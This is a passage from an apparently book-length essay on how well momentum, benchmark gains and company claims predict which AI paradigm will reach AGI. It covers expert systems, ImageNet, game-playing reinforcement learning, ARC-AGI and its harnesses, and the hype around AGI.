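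Textbooks suggest that academics had chosen the same paradigm. Haigh found that the main AI textbooks of the period dealt entirely with symbolic methods. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences, on the grounds that none of the attempts had succeeded. But not everyone who agreed on the paradigm believed the promises. At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which DARPA's self-driving vehicles failed, Japan gave up, every startup folded, and researchers renamed their projects to avoid association with AI. He said some people called this an "AI winter".

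McDermott thought it unlikely, but by the end of the decade much of it was happening. DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. Startups that had sold expensive workstations for the programming language Lisp could not compete with cheap personal computers. Maintenance was an even deeper problem, because companies that had bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few other firms could afford that. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without achieving its larger aims.

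Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which companies began to sell at about the same time. Both started from bold and disputed ideas, led to impressive prototypes and reached the market through startups close to universities, and their inventors won Turing Awards. Databases became standard, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. An observer in 1984 who looked only at prestige, money and new companies would have struggled to tell which technology would last. Looking at how the cost of a system changed as it grew would have been more useful.

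Cyc, the most ambitious symbolic project, had the same difficulty on a larger scale. Douglas Lenat started it in the 1980s to give a machine everyday knowledge. He estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but Lenat's larger vision has not come true.

Historians disagree about how many AI winters there have been. Cardon and colleagues describe a first one in the early 1970s that froze both symbolic AI and neural networks. Haigh says it never happened, because the AI research community grew steadily through that decade, and that the real winter began in the late 1980s and lasted about twenty years. Part of the disagreement is about whether a winter has to affect the whole field. AAAI also counts periods when funding dried up for only one branch of AI, such as neural networks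 or robotics. Neural networks clearly had such a period in the 1970s, whether or not the rest of AI did.

Besides damaging companies, a collapse like this affects research funding and trends, as Ted Senator argues in *Implications for AI Research*, which compares the expert-system boom with today's LLM boom. But some researchers benefited. In another column, *Between the Booms*, Haigh writes that AI became more pluralistic as people lost faith in the formerly dominant approaches. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the cheap computers that had displaced expert systems later gave neural network researchers enough power to run networks with many layers.

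### ImageNet

ImageNet is a database of millions of labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest in which programs had to sort images into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. A program made an error if the correct label was not among its five best guesses. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the official results:

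| Year | Team | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (winner) | hand-designed image features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (winner) | hand-designed image features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | ISI (runner-up) | hand-designed image features | 26.2% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (winner) | deep neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (winner) | deep neural networks | 11.7% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built SuperVision at the University of Toronto. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (reissued in 2017), reports an error rate of 15.3 percent for an entry that used additional training images. On the same data as its rivals, SuperVision beat the runner-up by 9.8 percentage points. The older methods had improved by only 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011, and in 2012 the best of them did slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

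Computer vision researchers had not expected this result. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that most of them thought a vision system needed careful design by people who understood the task. A leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun's group because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' opinion, taught nothing about how to design a vision system. A vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed said that when Krizhevsky presented the result in October 2012, prominent researchers in the audience objected that the method would fail on other problems.

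Yet the field changed methods within a year. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep neural networks, and 24 teams took part, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. The result was hard to dismiss because it came from a contest that vision researchers already took seriously, and contestants did not have the answers for the test images. It was also easy to build on, since Krizhevsky and colleagues had trained the network in less than a week on two ordinary graphics cards and made their core code public. They reported that removing any of the network's middle layers made it worse and predicted that faster chips and larger datasets would make it better, and a doubter could test these claims in a few weeks.

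The winning network used an old method. The vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues recalled that when someone asked LeCun whether it was really different from his models of the 1980s, he answered that it was exactly the same. LeCun had built networks at Bell Labs that read handwritten postal codes, and banks used the technology to check the amounts on cheques. But from about 1995 to 2007, neural networks were out of favour for a second time. Conferences rejected papers about them, and the vision researcher remembered that nobody wanted to eat with LeCun when he visited the researcher's laboratory. A small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio depended on support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

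Support-vector machines were the favourite in those years. They did very well on small datasets, and their training problem is convex, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one overall. A neural network can get stuck in a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Critics treated this as a serious flaw, but LeCun argued that if networks worked without a guarantee of finding the best solution, the theory was at fault. He also told doubters that they didn't have enough data to see what networks could do.

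LeCun was right about the data. Krizhevsky and colleagues conclude that deep networks had disappointed in the 1980s because they needed far more labelled examples and computing power. But his argument would have been hard to assess in 2000, because supporters of almost any struggling paradigm can say that it needs more time or resources. Block had asked for patience with multilayer perceptrons in 1970, and Lenat could have asked for the same for Cyc. LeCun's version was better because someone could test it by collecting a large dataset, as the creators of ImageNet did.

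Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that the 2012 ImageNet contest changed how researchers judged methods as well as which method they preferred. One method may do best with little data and another with a lot, so their ranking depends partly on how much data the test provides. ImageNet provided plenty, which suited deep learning. As researchers committed to deep learning, they came to care more about problems with plenty of data and computing power, which made deep learning look even better.

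The contest therefore did not show that deep learning was the best method for everything. But neural networks soon transformed speech recognition and machine translation too, and a biased choice of test can't explain that, because other researchers had chosen those tasks. The result also didn't settle anything about AGI. Müller and Bostrom began their survey a month after Krizhevsky's presentation, and most of their respondents did not select neural networks.

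### Reinforcement learning and games

The next wave of excitement came from inside deep learning. In 2013 DeepMind combined a neural network with reinforcement learning to play Atari video games, using only the screen image and the score. In a larger test in 2015, it trained a single design separately on each of 49 games, and the design reached more than 75 percent of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. It scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

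DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo had first learned by imitating human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and after three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind soon extended the method to chess and shogi. In 2019 an OpenAI system beat the world champions at the team video game *Dota 2*, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank at *StarCraft II*.

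Many researchers understandably thought reinforcement learning was the main route to AGI. One general recipe had mastered a series of increasingly complex games, and since AlphaGo Zero had needed no human examples, human ability did not seem to set a limit. In 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a platform for training general agents on games, websites and other software. As late as 2021, David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, and three colleagues argued in *Reward Is Enough* that maximising reward could produce most of the abilities we associate with intelligence. Researchers also put a lot of computing power into the approach. AlphaGo Zero is at the top of an OpenAI chart, reproduced by Dotan and Milli, of the computation used for landmark AI systems.

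Others were less impressed by reinforcement learning. In 2016, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, with learning from unlabelled data as the bulk of it and reinforcement learning as only the cherry on top. There were also practical reasons to doubt that success in games would carry over to other tasks. A game has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can easily play it millions of times, but most human work isn't like this. After practising for the equivalent of about 45,000 years, OpenAI's *Dota* system could play only *Dota*.

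LLMs unexpectedly overtook this approach. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained to predict text, but users found that it could translate, summarise or answer questions after seeing a few examples. Human writing covers nearly every subject, and a model that predicts text gets feedback on every word, whereas a Go program may learn only whether it won or lost at the end of a long game. By the time ChatGPT appeared in 2022, few people still expected agents trained from scratch on games to reach AGI first.

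Reinforcement learning nevertheless came back. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT on human feedback, and then in 2024 to train o1, its first reasoning model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described an unusually clear experiment, in which it rewarded an LLM for correct final answers and for using the right format, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Reinforcement learning now worked so well because the LLM had already learned enough from text to get some answers right and earn rewards, whereas the Atari program had no such prior knowledge to help it in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

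Enthusiasts for AlphaGo were right that a system could learn a great deal from success and failure on tasks whose results can be checked, but wrong to expect an agent to do so without first learning from human writing.

### How well did momentum do?

| Episode | Where momentum pointed | What followed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, from 1958 | neural networks | symbolic AI led for decades | misled |
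| Expert systems, 1980s | hand-written rules | the market collapsed | misled |
| ImageNet, 2012 | deep learning | deep learning led in most of AI | informed |
| Games, 2013–2019 | reinforcement learning from scratch | LLMs led, then absorbed reinforcement learning | mixed |

Two of these scores depend on choices that others could reasonably make differently. Judged after sixty years instead of twenty, the publicity of 1958 pointed to the right family of methods, though nobody could have built an LLM with the computers of the time. The score for games depends on how finely one divides paradigms. AlphaGo used deep learning, so people who took it as evidence for deep learning in general did well, but those who took it as evidence for self-play over text prediction did badly for several years. ImageNet results likewise weren't evidence that predicting text would matter more than recognising images.

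The kind of momentum seems to matter more than the amount. Expert systems had more money and customers in 1985 than neural networks had in 2012, but their costs grew as people added rules, while deep networks improved as people added data and computing power. The game-playing results also came from real improvement with scale, which is probably why part of that approach survived.

A paradigm's lack of momentum did not reliably predict that it would fail. Experts gave up on neural networks around 1970 and again in the late 1990s, and both times they were wrong about the long run. Reinforcement learning seemed peripheral in 2021 and was central again by 2025. Even symbolic AI has a new use, checking the mathematical proofs that LLMs write. In each case a small number of people had kept working on the method, and it recovered when something it had lacked became available: a training algorithm,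 data, or a model with broad prior knowledge.

This doesn't mean that a neglected paradigm is likely to come back. People write histories of neglected methods that later succeeded, but rarely of those that stayed neglected. Analog computers fell out of favour in the mid-1960s, at about the same time as the perceptron, and digital machines have remained dominant since. The hand-designed image features that lost in 2012 have not recovered either. To estimate how often abandoned approaches return, one would have to list every approach that AI researchers had dropped by, say, 1990, including those now forgotten, and trace what happened to each.

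Four cases are also too few to give a success rate for momentum, and they are famous because something dramatic happened in them. A paradigm that grew steadily and delivered roughly what people expected would be less likely to make the list, so the sample probably makes momentum look less reliable than it is. The cases are not independent, since three of them involve neural networks, and Hinton and LeCun were prominent during two. Finally, the scores measure success by today's leading systems. If AGI turns out to need something very different from deep learning, the momentum that followed ImageNet will also have favored the wrong paradigm.

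## What does a benchmark gain show about the method behind it?

The ImageNet contest persuaded most computer vision researchers to change methods within a year, largely through one number, the winner's error rate. Anyone who wants to argue from a number like that to the conclusion that a paradigm will reach AGI needs four more claims:

1. The higher score reflects a greater ability.
2. The ability carries over to tasks outside the test.
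3. The gain comes from the paradigm's core method, rather than from something added to it.
4. Systems of this kind will keep improving until they reach AGI.

Any of these claims can be false even if the ones above it are true. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 percent sure of all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). That is the chance that this argument works. The paradigm's chance of reaching AGI could be higher, since it might succeed even if the benchmark were worthless.

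### Does a higher score mean a greater ability?

Scores can rise through contamination, when test questions or close copies of them get into a model's training data. Researchers can check for it by writing new questions of the same kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote roughly 1,200 word problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions. Some model families scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, but the strongest models' scores hardly fell. Contamination had inflated some scores but did not explain most of the progress.

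Companies can also get a better score by choosing which results to publish. On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site ranks models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site let a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of the votes between them. Part of the gain is luck, just as the highest of ten dice rolls is usually above average. The researchers gained an advantage on the real site even when the versions they submitted were identical.

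*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) points out that even honest votes measure how persuasive typical users find an answer to a typical question, which may have little to do with long, consequential work.

FrontierMath, a set of several hundred difficult, unpublished mathematics problems, raised the question of who can see a benchmark's contents. The research organisation Epoch AI released it in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But the version of o3 that OpenAI released the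 following April scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it. The released model was different, and OpenAI had probably let the earlier one use more computing power, so the lower score does not prove cheating. Still, outsiders could not tell in December 2024 how much of the improvement was real.

Even a clean, complete and independent score can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows two checks from social science. Different tests of mathematical reasoning should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with tests of something else (discriminant validity). Many benchmark designers don't run such checks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had experts review 445 articles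 from leading conferences, and only about 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked differently on two benchmark indexes in September 2026. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Epoch's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, put Astra clearly first. On the index from Artificial Analysis, another evaluator, it scored 61 points, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. The two indexes weigh different skills, so both may be accurate, but they can't both be good measures of the same general ability.

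### ARC-AGI and the o3 result

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, wanted a test that nobody could prepare for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. By this definition, beating a Go champion is weak evidence of intelligence if the program needed millions of practice games. The same objection applies to LLMs, which learn from far more text than anyone could read.

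Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of its border. The puzzles require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is. Since every puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, a system should not be able to solve them from memory or by finding patterns in a large dataset.

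For five years the test was very hard for AI. A contest in 2020 drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20 percent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). LLMs did worse. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, although models had improved enormously on other benchmarks in between. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results*, but Claude 3.5 scored 14 percent without reasoning at length before answering.

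Systems built specially for the puzzles outscored these general models. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33 to 55.5 percent that year, but that the benchmark was still unbeaten on 5 December 2024. One successful technique was test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on a puzzle's own examples before it answers.

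Fifteen days later, OpenAI presented o3's results on 100 unpublished puzzles. The model scored 75.7 percent at a cost of about $26 per puzzle. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5 percent at about $4,560 per puzzle, based on prices that ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) later revised. The extra computing power raised the score by about 12 percentage points and brought the cost per puzzle to nearly a thousand times the roughly $5 that ARC Prize had paid people.

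OpenAI had also trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without this training for comparison. Melanie Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* notes that a solver was supposed to need little task-specific training, and ideally little computing power. By that standard, the result was less impressive than the headline score suggested. But o3 had to find rules for 100 puzzles it had not seen, which GPT-4o had been unable to do however much was spent on it.

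Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough. He argued that it must work differently from the LLMs of 2019 to 2023, because making those models larger would never have produced its score. In his view, an ordinary LLM stores millions of small programs and retrieves the one that fits the prompt. He suggested that o3 instead searches for a new program, written as a chain of reasoning in ordinary language, while another model evaluates which attempts are promising.

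Four years of scaling had raised scores by only 5 points, which supports the first part of this argument. Chollet acknowledged that his explanation of how o3 works was speculation. He also thought that such a system depended on examples of reasoning labelled by human experts. DeepSeek's experiment with rewards a month later suggests that this was wrong, or at least not true of all reasoning models.

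Chollet did not consider o3 to be AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He said it might score below 30 percent on the next version of the test, while a smart person could score over 95 percent.

### What happened when the test changed

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but required more steps of reasoning. The version of o3 that OpenAI released that spring scored 3 percent at its medium setting, while the average person scored 60 percent, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The comparison with December's result is imperfect, because the released o3 was a different model and mostly failed to respond in time at high settings. Still, the ability to find new rules in one set of grid puzzles carried over poorly to a harder set in the same format.

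The gap then closed quickly. ARC Prize reported that, in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 percent at $2.20 per puzzle and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54 percent at $30. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best score in the foundation's own contest, where programs run offline on limited hardware, rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026.

The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from preparation. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched numbers to the correct ARC colours, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. A company could also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The colour matching shows that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show that the data included the answers to the private puzzles, or how much familiarity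 with the format raised the model's score.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, was a bigger change. The solver plays small games on a 64-by-64 grid without instructions, so it has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score for each completed level is the ratio of human actions to AI actions, squared and capped slightly above the human level. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets (10/100)², or 1 percent. Completing every level with twice the human number of actions would earn 25 percent. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent.

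This table compares early LLM scores on each version with those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026, as ARC Prize and Faisal give them:

| Version | Early LLM score | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3.0% (o3, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Opus 4.6, 2026) | 70.3% or 100%, depending on the set-up |

These results show that extrapolating from past trends is risky. LLMs gained 5 points on the first version in the four years to 2024. At that rate they would have needed another 64 years to reach 85 percent, but o3 passed that mark within months. On the third version, leading models scored below 1 percent in spring 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September. Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected.

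A benchmark can also hide later progress once it is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to 100 percent that better systems can't score much higher. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, avoids this ceiling as long as someone can supply longer tasks.

### Which method earned the score?

The two scores for GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-3 come from different harnesses, the software that sends a model information, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness deleted its model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game became too long.

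OpenAI switched on two existing settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are fair as long as testers report them along with the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The headline's comparison is less fair, because it sets Sol's score on the public games against Opus 5's 30.2 percent on the official games, which are harder. Sol scored 7.8 percent on the official games.

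Memory mattered even more for GPT-6 Astra. It scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model keep notes, and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With the standard harness, letting Astra reason more raised its score from 38.6 to 62.7 percent. With the adapter, it scored at least 98 percent even at the medium reasoning setting.

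Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is only partly right to credit the harness for the near-perfect score. The harness added 37 points to Astra's score, but Sol, the older model, scored only 38.3 percent with similar memory settings and easier games, so the newer model accounts for a gain of at least 60 points. The harness also contains no advice about how to play, and human players are also allowed to remember what they were thinking.

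Some harnesses contain such advice. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried the harnesses on other games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another. The first result reflects the researchers' insight at least as much as the model's ability. NVIDIA (2026) likewise raised Opus 5's score from about 30 to 100 percent with its own agent system, but the 100 percent was on public games, and the foundation considers scores on those worthless as evidence of progress towards AGI.

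The choice of harness can even change which model comes first. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 100 percent to 97.7 with adapters, but lost by 70.3 to 81.2 with the standard harness. So a small leaderboard gap between two models is poor evidence about which company has the better method, let alone which paradigm is better.

People also disagree about which paradigm Astra's success supports. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, because he had argued for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade. Someone who favours LLMs could reply that a trained network wrote the rules itself, so nobody had to build the symbolic part by hand. Both readings fit the score, and choosing between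 them would require knowing how OpenAI trained Astra, which Marcus complains outsiders know very little about.

Very different methods can get respectable scores on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger built a symbolic system with no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports that it scored 13.33 percent on the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, the combination scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard, about 7 points more than the neural system's winning score, though on a different set of puzzles. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent. A score in this range is therefore not enough to show which paradigm is right.

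The highest scores come from systems built around LLMs, but it is hard to say which part of these systems is responsible. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open LLM write and test small programs for each puzzle, and another process checks and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices, not to any single component.

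The best way to assign credit for a gain is to change one part and leave the rest alone, as Krizhevsky and colleagues did when they removed layers from their ImageNet network. OpenAI did the same with the harness in its experiment with memory settings. Outsiders usually can't do this with the training of a commercial model, where such tests would settle most questions about paradigms. An addition to LLMs can also become part of their core method. The foundation notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a way of prompting GPT-3 from outside, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

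### Better test or moved goalpost?

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent judges of AI of moving the goalposts for AGI. Releasing a new version of ARC after each success may look like an example.

Chollet has a good defence. He had said many times before o3 that passing the first version would not amount to AGI, and work on the second had begun in 2022. In December 2024, he also said that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this standard, each new version tests whether such tasks still exist. The old result also still stands, and harder puzzles help show whether o3 had learned to reason abstractly or the first puzzles needed less abstract reasoning than Chollet believed.

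But the tasks are getting harder for people. A typical puzzle in the first version takes a person about 30 seconds, and one in the second takes about 300. The foundation could include a game in the third version if just two of ten testers finished it, though six or more finished many of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can invent new ideas, which most people find hard too. By Chollet's own standard, a low AI score on it would count against AGI only if its designers found forms of invention that ordinary people find easy.

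Chollet's claims about LLMs are harder to defend. He had long argued that LLMs could not adapt to new tasks, and when o3 adapted, he classed it as a new kind of system. The foundation still maintains that LLMs without extended reasoning do poorly on the first version of the benchmark. That may be true, but most people call o3 an LLM, so anyone who had taken Chollet to be predicting that LLMs would fail could reasonably conclude that his prediction was wrong.

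### Paid work and open problems

Some newer tests use practical work itself, so an AI's ability to do it doesn't have to be inferred from puzzles. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. The freelancers took about 29 hours per project on average. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

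The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the freelance projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. In the same table, GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent, even though it could play nearly all of ARC's games more efficiently than people. Skill at learning unfamiliar games does not fully carry over to producing a usable building plan or animation.

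The index is still a fixed collection of projects, though most are private, and it excludes work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. Because it measures a whole agent, including its tools and harness, it is better evidence that AI is becoming useful than evidence for a particular method.

An open mathematical problem has no known solution to memorise, so the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis leaves almost no doubt that the ability behind it, Alpöge's and Claude's together, is real. But proofs, unlike benchmarks, don't come with a count of failures. FrontierMath records how many problems a model failed to solve, while a company that tries a hundred open problems can announce only the three it solves. This worry is smaller for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had singled it out beforehand.

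### Who chooses the tests?

All these comparisons depend on which tests exist, and the leading paradigm influences that. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) showed that changing the tasks in a benchmark collection can change how methods rank. They argue that a method's success depends partly on whether it happens to suit the benchmarks popular at the time. Reviewers expect results on those benchmarks, so researchers develop methods that do well on them, and the benchmarks become more popular still.

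Today's tests tend to suit LLMs. Most are written as text or can easily be converted to it, and even ARC's games are given to the model as grids of symbols. Many have answers that a program can check, because human graders are slow and expensive. Companies also need tasks with checkable answers to train LLMs by reinforcement learning. Benchmark designers and LLM developers therefore concentrate on the same kinds of task, and scores rise fastest on the tasks that best suit the method.

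Chollet tried to use this influence in the other direction. He wrote in 2019 that he would measure his success by whether he drew researchers away from trying to beat humans at tests of skill and towards approaches such as program synthesis, in which a system writes a program to solve each new task. He did attract researchers' attention. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI were all reporting scores on his ARC benchmark for their new models, and their LLMs were improving rapidly on it.

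A paradigm with no suitable benchmark doesn't get this kind of publicity. A world model that only predicts what a camera will see next cannot attempt FrontierMath or write a freelancer's report, so it has no score to compare with an LLM's. The missing score isn't evidence that world models are further from AGI, but people who compare paradigms by published results may easily treat it as such.

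## How do company claims change what experts and the public expect?

People who cannot test a paradigm themselves often rely on what its developers say about it. These statements can change the technology as well as people's opinion of it, because a forecast that a technology will succeed can help it succeed.

The sociology of expectations studies how company claims change what people expect. A company's promise attracts investors and staff, who then work towards the promised result. Rivals start similar projects for fear of missing out. This effort makes the result more likely, and early progress makes the next promise easier to believe. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) follows this tradition in treating hype as something people use deliberately to win money and political support. Hype makes an opportunity seem about to disappear, so people commit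 before checking the claim.

But a promise can attract money and people even when it doesn't lead to a method that works. In the 1980s, Edward Feigenbaum's warnings about Japan helped make the case for public spending on expert systems, but the market for them still collapsed.

Vague promises tend to survive disappointment better than precise ones. Belsunces Gonçalves gives insulin as an example of a narrowly defined technology, where it is hard to recover from a failure. When a technology has many possible uses, its supporters can move on to another if one fails. AGI is about as general as a goal can be, so a company can present a chatbot, a coding agent or a theorem prover as a step towards it.

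The hype cycle, from the consultancy Gartner, is the best-known model of how expectations develop. Expectations for a new technology rise to an inflated peak and fall into disillusionment, then the technology finds its real uses and is steadily adopted. Belsunces Gonçalves cites critics who call the cycle a folk theory, or say that it is too simple and misleads decision-makers. The history of AI partly supports them. Neural networks fell out of favour twice before 2012, and expert systems never recovered their position after the crash. Even where the curve fits, it is of little use for prediction, because someone who saw enthusiasm rising for expert systems in 1984, or for deep learning in 2013, could have placed either one on the same slope.

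Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI has attracted "deep hype". Ordinary hype is short-lived because the product soon arrives or fails to. Deep hype is a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can check it now, and it can attract investment for years. It is unclear what AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will come and what it will be worth, and each of these uncertainties helps protect the promise. Venture capital suits this kind of promise because its investors accept many failures in the hope of a few enormous successes.

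The concept of deep hype fits some claims well. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and maybe ten times faster. It is hard to think of anything that could have happened in the following year to count against that. But a promise that nobody can check yet may still be true, and the concept does not help anyone tell which promises are. It also covers only part of what companies say, because their leaders have often given dates, some of which have passed.

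### Interested parties who know more

One member of the LEAP forecasting panel dismissed the "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests". This suspicion is reasonable, because a company raising money has a motive to sound confident whether or not its research is going well. Its confidence alone is therefore weak evidence.

However, a claim can be true even when the company making it benefits, and a company's staff see results before anyone else does. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI had an internal model that it described as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its public model. Outsiders who judged OpenAI by Astra would have underestimated the company.

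Both points matter, and readers can combine them by asking whether the company would have said the same thing without a private result behind it. Almost any AI company would say that AI will change the world, but hardly any would announce a proof and publish it for others to check if they did not have one. A remark that a breakthrough is close, like the one Hassabis made in January 2025, lies somewhere in between.

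### "Close to solving" a Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Another was about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid with velocity *u*. The right side adds up the effects of pressure (*p*), internal friction (*ν*) and any outside force (*f*). A second equation is the condition that the fluid can't be compressed. The problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup.

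Hassabis said that DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium Prize problem and that people would see it in "the next year or year and a half", or by about July 2026. He did not name the problem, but a press report later identified it as Navier–Stokes and described a discreet 20-person project.

LEAP then asked its panel in 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving 30 percent or less and another quarter giving 81 percent or more.

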